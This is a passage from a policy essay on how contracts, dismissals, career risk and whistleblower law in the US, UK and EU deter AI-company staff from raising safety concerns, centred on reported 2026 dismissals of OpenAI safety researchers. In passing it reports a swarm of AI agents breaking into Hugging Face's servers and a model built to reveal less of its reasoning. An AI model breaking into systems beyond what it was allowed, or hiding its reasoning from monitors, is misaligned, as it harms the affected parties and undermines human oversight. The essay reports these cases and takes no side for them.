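One DeepMind employee told The Washington Post that they doubted the ban was enforceable, and concluded that it must be meant to intimidate people. British law voids such a term only to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. The rest may survive, so employees have to work out for themselves whether what they want to say is protected. "Google should not sell AI to armies" is an opinion and probably isn't protected. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have limited visibility into how the Pentagon was using its AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Whether a statement like that is protected would depend on details such as what danger it pointed to and whom he told, and a tribunal could decide only after he had spoken.

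Winning also costs money. Suppose the researcher is 95% sure that a court would strike out the clause, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would sue her. Her defence would cost £300,000. The losing side in an English court usually pays most of the winner's costs, so if she won she would get back perhaps £200,000 and be £100,000 out of pocket. If she lost, the damages and both sides' costs would come to £1 million. Her expected loss from speaking is then

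5% × (95% × £100,000 + 5% × £1,000,000) = £7,250.

If a lawyer convinced her that the clause was certainly void, her expected loss would still be £5,000, because the company could still sue and she would have to defend herself. More than two-thirds of the deterrent comes from the risk of a lawsuit that she would win. Most people would not pay £5,000 to publish an opinion, and if sued she would also have to find the full £300,000 before recovering any of it. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any case in which a defence is expensive and defeat is unlikely.

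The recruit is also likely to know less than the company, whose lawyers drafted the clause and know which parts a court would refuse to enforce. Oddly, British law gives her more help when she leaves than when she joins. If she signs away her legal claims in a settlement agreement, the waiver is valid only if she has first had advice from an independent adviser. She needs no such advice to sign an employment contract, and she may well believe a clause that says "never" and lists no exemptions.

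The company loses nothing by leaving the clause in. If it never sues, no court rules against the wording, and the next recruit signs the same text. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the US labour board held in its 2023 decision on the Michigan hospital that merely offering an overbroad severance agreement breaks the law, whether or not the employee signs it or the employer tries to enforce it. The board reasoned that the offer itself is coercive because the employee must give up her rights to get the benefits.

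Lawyers reuse old templates, and a broad clause is the cautious choice for the drafter, so companies that keep such clauses may not intend to frighten people.

It is harder to say how much of the silence at Google DeepMind the clause explains. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) reproduces a post in which Kirsch wrote that staff are scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because their contracts forbid public criticism. Liguori told the BBC that people feared retaliation and damage to their careers, and felt watched. Those fears would remain if Google deleted the clause. The two employees who spoke to the Post did so anonymously, but they still worked there and could lose their jobs, so their caution is little evidence of the clause's effect. Liguori broke the ban, and told Ette Media that the real boundaries differ from what people think they are. She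 may be right, although she had already resigned by then and was willing to take the risk.

### What companies want from these terms

Companies have several legitimate reasons for restricting what employees say, and the clauses are often much wider than the reasons.

The most obvious reason for such restrictions is to protect trade secrets. This justifies a confidentiality clause and explains why DeepMind keeps some departing researchers away from competitors for up to a year. Google said that it uses these non-compete terms selectively to protect its "legitimate interests", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). But someone who criticises a public contract reveals no secret, so a ban on criticism adds almost nothing to this protection. The ban also lasted for life, while DeepMind's non-competes last at most a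 year.

Confidentiality clauses can also be too broad. An employee known as John Doe challenged Google's in a California court, arguing that it stopped him from describing his job to other employers. A judge agreed that it was too broad but declined to rule on his claim that it also blocked whistleblowing, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. Other California courts have struck down confidentiality terms on similar grounds, though the law firm Littler notes that in one of these cases the court said a properly drafted agreement that left people free to compete would survive. These rulings protect people's freedom to change jobs and help someone who wants to warn the public only incidentally. A company could redraft the clause to satisfy the courts and still forbid her to mention the missing test. Hrdy and Seaman recommend excluding public information, disclosures that the law requires,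 and an employee's general knowledge and skill. That would be a real improvement, but none of these exclusions covers a private test result that no law requires her to report.

Companies also use non-disparagement terms when settling disputes. Jenner & Block's *NLRB Limits Employers' Use of Non-Disparagement and Confidentiality Provisions* explains that employers want as much closure as possible. This is reasonable, and a departing employee may want it too. A clause could provide closure while covering only the dispute in question, binding both sides and expiring after a few years. Such a clause can still harm outsiders. The columnist Parmy Olson argues that secrecy about harassment protects the perpetrators and lets them do it again, and it could do the same for a manager who skips safety tests. Closure can't justify a clause in a contract signed on joining, because there is no dispute to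 settle yet.

Critics tend to underrate the argument that confidentiality lets a company trust its staff with information. When an employee challenged Google's confidentiality rules in 2016, a spokesperson said that the company frequently shares product launches and confidential business information with its staff, Fortune (2016) reported. If those details often reached the press, Google would presumably share less, and fewer people would be able to notice that a test was missing. The employee's lawsuit, however, alleged that a programme called Stopleaks required workers to report each other's disclosures. The argument from trust supports keeping internal documents private, but not forbidding a former employee to say what she thinks of a contract she read about in the news.

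Finally, a company may fear that a former insider will be wrong and that people will believe her. Spider's Web argues against the protesters that an employee can misjudge a risk, lack the business context or dislike a lawful decision. A ban on knowingly false statements would deal with the worst cases, many of which defamation law already covers, but it would not prevent honest mistakes. A lifetime ban on criticism prevents those mistakes, but it stops accurate criticism just as effectively, and the company decides which former employees to pursue.

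In a 2024 open letter asking for a "right to warn", AI company staff proposed, as a compromise, that companies promise not to use non-disparagement agreements against risk-related concerns, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Anthropic's exemption for safety works in much the same way. But when an exemption depends on the topic, someone has to decide what it covers. Kirsch's worry about oversight of military AI probably counts as a risk, but Liguori's objection to the Israeli contract is partly moral and partly political, and a company lawyer could argue either way. An employee who isn't sure would again have to estimate her chances in court. Google's new contracts avoid this problem for people who have left because they contain no ban on criticism.

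## Dismissal, career harm and loyalty to colleagues

Google's new recruits are free to criticise the company after they leave, but a contract that permits criticism does not protect a current employee's job. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, and a manager who wants to punish a critic can often find other grounds. Colleagues then have to guess why the person was dismissed, as OpenAI's staff did in October 2026.

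### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had been outspoken. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development, along with more than a thousand staff of AI companies.

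The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source, and Balesni says its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. Security staff called in several employees, including these three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete themselves. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, available in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

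OpenAI also had reason to deal with Greenblatt. In July a swarm of the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, examine what happened. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs, and OpenAI put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on both Signal and OpenAI's own Slack.

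The table compares the two sides' accounts, drawn from Hindustan Times, Financial Express and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story on KJZZ.

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. | A pretext for punishing people who spoke up about safety or worked with outsiders. |
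| Confidential information | They mishandled it. | They never shared any outside the company and were not the source for the Astra article. |
| Signal | The company had not approved it, but its use was not the sole reason. | Leaders cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice. |
| Wang's opening of an executive's email | The company had no problem with the access itself. | She heard that this was why she lost her job. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it, and she reported her mistake at once. |

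Neither side seems to dispute the phone checks, the Signal chats or the fact that Wang opened the email. All three researchers say they received no written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was the way he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

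The public does not know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, which policy it thinks they broke, or whether that policy existed when they acted. The researchers' open letter described OpenAI as developing its procedures for the METR investigation in real time. On 9 October the company said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but still gave no details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

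Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Korbak had once posted that he was quite unhappy with much of what the company did, and that he was glad he could say so. In the same period Balesni wrote publicly, as an OpenAI employee, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. If OpenAI dismissed people simply for expressing alarm, it would presumably have dismissed many of those who signed the July letter as well. The three had a less common record of extensive contact with outside researchers while the company was hunting for a leak. An employer with valuable secrets could find that suspicious without objecting to anyone's opinions about safety.

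OpenAI's handling of Wang's case is harder to understand. On 9 October it promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and opening the wrong email and then reporting it sounds like one. Either she left out something important or the company was less forgiving than it claimed. The company said the access itself was fine, which suggests that it objected to something else, perhaps what happened to the contents, but Wang says she shared them with nobody.

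Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives took up the case on 29 October. In a letter to Altman, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). In November OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would get access to its internal systems, as the three researchers had urged. It kept the right to withhold material for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to Inc. Russia.

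### Three other contested departures

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also written a memo about OpenAI's security and refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. In a podcast interview that June, he said the company had told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI had not responded a week later, but in July it told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

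If his account is right, he had done something wrong, but he would have kept his job if he had never written the memo. Arguments about whether a dismissal was for misconduct or for speaking up tend to overlook that it can be for both, which could also be true of the 2026 dismissals. A company that checks a critic's phone may well find a violation that it would never have found, or would have forgiven, in another employee.

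In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee" and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that almost nobody could prove her dismissal was retaliation, and they think this in itself sends a message to everyone still at the company. They are campaigning for stronger protection, but their point would hold even if OpenAI's reason were true, because her colleagues can't check it.

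The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is thinner. According to Berg (2026), a former engineer sued it in a California court on 9 June 2026, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot Grok. The complaint gives only his side, so it is weak evidence of why xAI fired him. But a lawsuit that isn't dismissed or sent to arbitration can force an employer to hand over its internal messages about a dismissal, which colleagues and journalists cannot do.

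### Why a justified dismissal can silence people too

Suppose the company dismisses an outspoken colleague of the researcher who found the missing test. She knows that he criticised the company and that he is gone, but she doesn't know why.

She can still draw an inference. Say she previously thought there was a 20% chance that her company punishes critics. A company that does so would dismiss an outspoken employee with a probability of 30% in a given year. A fair company might dismiss him too, for a genuine breach, with a probability of 5%. Once she sees the dismissal, her estimate that the company punishes critics becomes

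(20% × 30%) / (20% × 30% + 80% × 5%) = 60%.

She has reasoned correctly, and her estimate has tripled, even if her company is in fact fair and dismissed him for selling secrets.

A denial from the company should leave her estimate at 60%, because a company that dismisses people for raising concerns will deny it, just as a fair company will. Reasons that other people can check should change her estimate. Suppose a fair company could back up 90% of its dismissals with such reasons, and a punishing company only 10%. If her company gives such reasons, her estimate falls to about 14%, lower than before the dismissal.

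The effect on her own decision is large. She has $2 million in unvested equity. Speaking up raises her chance of dismissal by 25 percentage points if the company punishes critics, and not at all if it doesn't.

| What she has seen | Chance that the company punishes critics | Expected loss from speaking |
|---|---|---|
| No dismissal | 20% | $100,000 |
| A dismissal and a denial | 60% | $300,000 |
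| A dismissal with reasons that others can check | 14% | $71,000 |

The numbers are invented, and the chance of dismissal at a fair company is probably set too low for companies like OpenAI. People who work with outside evaluators handle sensitive information around them every week, so they have more opportunities to break a rule. If a fair company would have a 10% chance of dismissing such a person, her estimate rises only to 43%. She also shouldn't count the dismissal of three people after one investigation as three separate pieces of evidence. Her estimate should still rise, though, unless she thinks a fair company would be as likely as a vindictive company to dismiss an outspoken person.

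The blogger thezvi reached a similar conclusion about the 2026 dismissals. He wrote that he could not tell whether OpenAI had fired whistleblowers on a pretext or had no choice, but that the dismissals would discourage people from speaking up either way. He also thought OpenAI's past behaviour made suspicion reasonable. In the example's terms, staff who remember the 2024 exit papers start with an estimate well above 20%.

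### Unclear rules make people keep a wider distance

Korbak's colleagues don't know exactly what he did wrong, so they can't easily avoid just that and carry on with everything else. According to what he says he heard, his offence might have been using Signal, setting the messages to disappear, something he told METR, or talking to an outsider without telling the right person. A cautious colleague will avoid all of these, and may also stop replying to METR.

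The three urged OpenAI in their letter to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" a week earlier, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The three have an obvious interest in portraying the dismissals as harmful, and OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with such organisations. But Korbak later told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too frightened to tell the outside auditors what was going on. If she is right, giving the auditors office space and logins won't help much, because they need someone to tell them which records are worth reading.

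Anthropic took a different approach in October 2026, when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" and said its employees should share information with them, except for a few categories such as model architectures. An Anthropic employee can be fairly sure she may tell a METR evaluator about a skipped test. OpenAI's employees may have the same permission in practice, but since October they have had more reason to doubt it.

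A clear rule can still forbid too much. The three were worried about new architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and Anthropic's exception covers architectures. Someone at Anthropic with the same worry would know she could not take the design to METR. She might still be able to tell METR that the company was considering a less readable model, but she would not know how much more she could say. Companies have a serious reason for the exception, since a design is very valuable to competitors and easy to pass on.

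### What a company could publish

A company that had dismissed someone for a genuine breach could do a number of things that would be awkward for a company that was retaliating:

- **Give the employee written reasons and leave her free to publish them.** They should identify the rule, when staff learned of it, and roughly what she did. False reasons would be risky, because she could answer them point by point.
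- **Report how it treated other people who broke the same rule.** OpenAI's investigators interviewed several people besides the three. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, Signal was not the real reason. If the company dismissed people with no history of criticism for the same conduct, its account would be much stronger.
- **Have someone independent review the decision.** A board committee or outside law firm could read the evidence and publish a page of findings without revealing any secrets. The reviewer should not report to an executive whom the employee had criticised.
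- **Publish yearly totals.** Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 250 have raised a formal safety concern, and it dismisses 20 people for mishandling information. If complainants were no more likely than others to lose their jobs, there would be about one of them among the 20. Finding six would need explaining.

Of these, written reasons would take the least effort and are perhaps the most useful. OpenAI said it didn't give details because it generally keeps individual employment matters private, and thezvi accepts that it might have legal and ethical reasons to stay quiet. Privacy is a good reason not to publish an accusation, but it doesn't explain why the employee herself should have nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns.

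Companies have a better argument when they say that explaining how they caught someone would help the next leaker. Their lawyers will also point out that anything in writing may reappear in court. That is a reason for the company to stay quiet, but it shouldn't reassure employees, because written reasons are useful to a court mainly when they are wrong or inconsistent.

The yearly totals would also be hard to interpret. They will be small at most companies, so a single dismissal can look like a pattern. People whose work involves outsiders are more likely both to raise safety concerns and to break information rules, so a higher dismissal rate among people who raise concerns would not prove retaliation. I expect the totals to be most useful after several years, or if several companies publish them in the same form.

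### What dismissal does to a career

A researcher who works on the most advanced AI models and loses her job has only a handful of other employers to apply to, while a software engineer who loses her job at a bank has thousands. In July 2026 Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed the call for slower development were about 8 to 10% of the staff at the leading companies, which implies a total of 14,000 to 17,000. That is about as many people as work at a single large university, and many of them have worked with each other.

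In such a small field, an informal phone call can do more damage than a written reference, which at many American companies confirms little more than dates and job title. A dismissal for "mishandling sensitive information" is probably the worst thing an AI company could learn about an applicant, because these companies all fear leaks. A hiring manager who suspects the accusation is false may still choose someone else. Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three, and such rumours would be hard to answer in a job interview.

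Even senior staff can fear that criticising their employer will harm their careers. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's conduct towards a small nonprofit that had accused it of intimidation. According to Fortune (2025), he began by calling his post "possibly a risk to my whole career", before making the mild criticism that the conduct "doesn't seem great". A junior colleague could reasonably conclude that stronger words would be riskier.

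A company can damage a researcher's career without dismissing her, because researchers build their reputations by publishing and the company decides what they may publish. In 2024 Kokotajlo described a chilling effect on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over publication decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (2024). A researcher whose papers are repeatedly held up in review may never be sure whether her opinions are the cause.

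Critics can still find work. METR hired Greenblatt even though OpenAI's investigators had reportedly suspected him, and Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment firm. However, both were already well known. Nonprofits have fewer jobs and usually can't offer equity, so most people who moved to one would give up most of their future pay.

Immigration rules give some employees less time to recover from dismissal. A worker on an H-1B visa, the most common American visa for skilled staff, generally has at most 60 days after her job ends to find another employer willing to sponsor her, change to another status or leave the country. Her spouse and children usually depend on the same visa. If the company was also sponsoring her for permanent residence, a new employer will probably have to repeat much of the process. A citizen could spend half a year looking for the right job without risking her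 right to stay in the country. A retaliation lawsuit can take years, so it is unlikely to be resolved before the 60 days run out.

She would also need a lawyer, preferably before she speaks. Twenty hours of advice at $800 an hour would cost $16,000. After a dismissal, many employment lawyers will work for a share of the winnings, often a third or more, so she could sue without paying up front. But they choose cases they expect to win, so they are less likely to take one in which only the employer knows why it dismissed her. A few laws help by presuming retaliation when a dismissal closely follows a report.

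### Loyalty to a team and its mission

Many employees would find it hard to report their colleagues even if nobody could punish them for it. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff*, Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young (2013) ran five studies of how people weigh fairness against loyalty when deciding whether to report wrongdoing. People who valued fairness more highly relative to loyalty were more willing to report. Participants who were asked to write a short essay on the importance of fairness were also more willing to report unethical behaviour than those who wrote about loyalty. The same was true when workers in an online marketplace had a real chance to report someone.

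In another of the studies, 74 people described an occasion when they had reported unethical behaviour, and 61 described one when they had kept quiet. The three psychologists wrote in The New York Times that those who had spoken up used ten times as many words about fairness and justice, while those who had kept quiet used twice as many about loyalty.

These experiments are good evidence that loyalty matters, since the essays were assigned at random and so can't reflect existing differences between participants. They are weaker evidence of how much it matters at an AI company. The stakes in the online marketplace were tiny, and nobody risked a career or a friendship. Both groups in the memory study may have chosen flattering explanations afterwards, because it is more pleasant to write that you were loyal than that you were scared. The effect of a short essay probably fades within days, while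 an employee spends years with her team.

The conflict may also be different for the researcher with the missing test. The studies were about misconduct, where fairness calls for reporting and loyalty for silence, but skipping a test might not be misconduct. The person who decided to skip it may be a friend who was working until midnight to meet the launch date, and telling a regulator could end his career even if she only wants the company to run the test. SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, among others, and in November 2026 he sued OpenAI over its testing of AI agents. An OpenAI employee who wrote to him now would be helping him sue the company she and her colleagues work for.

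Loyalty can also be a reason to speak up. Waytz, Dungan and Young suggested presenting whistleblowing as loyalty to a larger group. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI similarly described themselves in their letter as acting in line with the company's mission and as immensely proud to have been on the team. People join AI companies partly because they believe in such missions, and a company that takes its mission seriously gives its staff grounds to object when it falls short.

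Belief in a company's mission more often seems to encourage silence, because of competition. An employee may think that a company which takes safety seriously should stay ahead of companies that don't, and that a scandal would slow it down. She can then see a warranted disclosure as a mistake. She may even be right, because if her company really is much more careful than its rivals and her disclosure delays it by six months, the public could end up worse off.

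But staff at each of five competing companies can believe that theirs is the most careful, and at least four of the five groups must be wrong. If they all stay silent for this reason, the public hears about none of the problems, including those at the least careful company. The argument also depends on what the employee would reveal. Learning that a company skipped a cyberattack test does not help a rival build a better model, and running the test might delay the company by a few days.

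The case for confidentiality is much stronger for technical secrets. After The Information's article about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused but worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race to build models that people can't monitor. If rivals learned from a leak that hiding a model's reasoning made it more capable, they might copy the technique. The source may have leaked the story out of concern for safety, but the leak could have made the problem worse. Greenblatt and the OpenAI researchers had chosen to work on an agreement between companies, which Balesni says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

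### Waiting for a colleague to speak

The researcher may also stay silent because other people know about the missing test. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could also hear it.

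This doesn't necessarily mean that larger groups fail to act. If five listeners each had an independent 31% chance of going for help, there would be an 84% chance that at least one would go, almost the same as for the single listener. But the researcher's colleagues share the same deterrents, so their decisions are far from independent. A seizure is also obviously an emergency, whereas a missing test is much less clearly a problem, and people often judge unclear situations by watching each other. If ten colleagues know the test is missing and none seems worried, each may take the others' calm as a sign that somebody has dealt with it.

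Employees may also stay silent because they think the company already knows about a problem. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. Colleagues who heard about the warning could decide that they did not need to repeat it or, if they also heard about the reply, that repeating it would not help.

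Speaking together reduces the risk to each person. The 2024 "right to warn" letter had 13 signatories, and about half of them stayed anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In 2026 more than a thousand people signed the call for slower development, which was easier to sign because it asked the government to act and did not accuse any particular company. The researcher can't get the same protection when reporting her missing test, since perhaps ten people know about it and an unsigned letter from one of them would not stay anonymous for long. She could at least ask the other nine whether anyone has reported it, although that would tell them she was thinking of doing so.

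## What whistleblower law protects and what it leaves out

If the researcher decides not to wait for a colleague, she should probably see an employment lawyer before she tells anyone else. She can usually describe the missing test to the lawyer safely. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects her from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, as long as she does so only to report or investigate a suspected breach of law, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

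The lawyer would then ask five questions:

1. Does the law cover someone in her position?
2. Does it cover what she wants to report?
3. Does it cover the person she wants to tell?
4. How sure does she have to be?
5. What can she recover if the company punishes her anyway?

If the answer to any of the first three is no, she has no protection, even if her report is true and important. The table gives rough answers for the missing cyberattack test, assuming she did the same job in each place.

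| | California | Elsewhere in the US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Any employee for breaches of law, but only safety-risk staff for dangers that break no law | Depends on the state | Employees and many contractors | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others |
| What | Breaches of law, and catastrophic risks | Usually breaches of law, and also dangers in a few states | Breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, cover-ups | Breaches of EU rules, including the AI Act since August 2026 |
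| To whom | Government or people inside the company | Usually the same | The employer or a listed body, and the press under strict conditions | The employer or an authority, and the press under strict conditions |
| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Usually a reasonable or good-faith belief | Reasonable belief, with a higher bar for outside recipients | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true |
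| Remedy | Lawsuit, lost pay, legal fees | Varies widely | Compensation without the usual cap | Varies by country, but the employer must justify the dismissal |
| The missing test | Good protection if skipping it broke SB 53, otherwise weak | Doubtful in most states | Uncertain, and best if the company broke a promise to customers | Probably protected if the AI Act required the test |

### California

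California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a breach of any law to a government agency or to someone inside the company who can act on it. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives AI companies new legal duties, so their staff have more breaches to report. It also protects some reports of danger when nobody has broken a law.

The researcher should report a breach if she can. If the company promised in its published framework to run a cyberattack test before every release, skipping it may have broken SB 53. The act also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and the company said in its release notes that the model had completed its safety evaluations. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, so she would still be protected if a manager later showed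 that last month's test was an adequate substitute.

An employee who finds a safety gap by accident would have a much harder time reporting it as a danger, because SB 53 protects such reports only from staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of a few listed ways, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

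The list includes expert-level help with biological and similar weapons, escape from human control, and certain acts, including cyberattacks, carried out "with no meaningful human oversight". A model that attacks a power grid on its own could therefore count, but one that helps criminals attack it while they direct each step might not, even if the damage is the same.

Even a researcher who does work on safety would find it hard to have reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger" if the company never ran the test that would have revealed one. Without the test, nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. California's law therefore protects her best if the company broke a written promise.

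Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The earlier draft that LawAI described gives some idea of the changes. It would have protected contractors as well as employees, and it listed cyberattacks separately, without requiring the model to act alone. But its threshold was higher, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the final act is broader in that respect.

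Legislators may have had a decent reason to limit protection to safety staff, who are less likely than others to mistake a harmless irregularity for a catastrophe. But the limit excludes the people most likely to notice a skipped test by accident, who work elsewhere in the company, and it lets managers influence who is protected by deciding who has safety duties.

SB 53 also bars companies from adopting or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that stops covered staff from making a protected disclosure. Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared SB 53 with a federal bill, considers this important because otherwise a company could cancel the protection with a broad NDA. An NDA still binds employees who talk to anyone not on SB 53's list of recipients. This limit would affect the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. By their account, the company objected largely to their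 contact with METR, and outside evaluators like METR are not on the list.

If a company retaliates against a whistleblower, she can sue, ask a judge for a temporary order and recover her legal fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

### Elsewhere in the United States

An engineer who makes the same discovery in Seattle or Austin has less legal protection. According to LawAI, no federal statute covers all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has written separate protections for particular industries and subjects, including railways and food processing, but not yet for AI.

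Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with OpenAI's July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. They argue that if an employee had foreseen the breach and warned a government body, it would be unclear whether the law protected that employee. They name New York as the one state that protects more than reports of illegal conduct. Illinois is another. According to LawAI, a statute there protects anyone who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Texas is close to the other extreme. Its courts let private employees sue if they were fired for refusing to commit a crime, but have declined to extend this to employees who report one.

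In many states she might also argue that dismissing her violated public policy. LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether a court will accept this argument. The argument could win her compensation later, but it won't do much to persuade her to speak.

Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company went public in November 2026, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic employee who found a false safety claim could argue that it misled investors. This would probably work only if the claim was important enough to affect the share price, and she would have to describe a danger to the public as a danger to shareholders. OpenAI's staff don't have this option while their company is private.

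### The United Kingdom

British law protects a wider range of reports than California's and has no threshold of 50 casualties. A worker can report a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to any individual's health or safety, or an attempt to conceal either. She must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of these and that disclosing it is in the public interest.

She would still struggle with the missing test. Tribunals have read "likely" danger to mean more probable than not, and she can't say that about a model nobody tested. Britain also has no law requiring the test. But contractual duties count as legal obligations, so she would have a better case if the company's contracts with customers required it to test each model.

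The requirements are stricter for telling a regulator than for telling an employer, and stricter still for telling a newspaper. A worker can tell her employer on the basis of a reasonable belief. She can also go to a regulator or other body on an official list, none of which oversees AI safety in general, but she must then also reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true and that the matter is within that body's remit. She can go to a newspaper only if, among other conditions, she isn't acting for personal gain, she has already told her employer or has good reason to fear retaliation, and a tribunal finds the disclosure reasonable in all the circumstances.

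Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. This covers settlement agreements as well as employment contracts. If a Google DeepMind engineer made a protected disclosure about a danger, a lifetime ban on criticism could not legally prevent it. But section 43J doesn't penalise a company for writing an overbroad clause.

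In Britain, a dismissed whistleblower can claim unfair dismissal from her first day at work, without the cap that limits most awards. If she applies within seven days, a tribunal may order the company to keep paying her until the hearing. But to win this kind of claim, she must show that the disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal, which is where her case is weakest. Leopold Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI would have given him only a warning for a leak if he hadn't also written a critical memo. Someone in his position could lose in Britain if a tribunal thought that the leak mattered more.

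### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission opened a confidential channel for AI reports in November 2025, so for about eight months insiders could use the channel without this protection.

The AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Skipping a cyberattack test could break that duty, and the EU Whistleblower Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without strictly breaking them. To be protected, an employee who reported the skipped test would need reasonable grounds to believe her information was true.

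The EU Whistleblower Directive has rules of proof that are unusually favorable to whistleblowers. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer must show that it had other, justified grounds. She can go public if an authority fails to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The directive also overrides contracts that waive these rights.

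All of this depends on where she works. The AI Act applies to an American company that sells its model in Europe, but a researcher in San Francisco who writes to the Commission can't use the directive in an American court. SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include foreign authorities either. She would probably be safer sending the same information to California's Attorney General.

### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

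Section 43J voids a contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. An American securities rule goes further and makes the term itself a violation. Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can enforce the rule without finding an employee who stayed silent.

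The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. The agreements did allow employees to report to the agency, but the SEC objected that they removed the financial incentive to do so.

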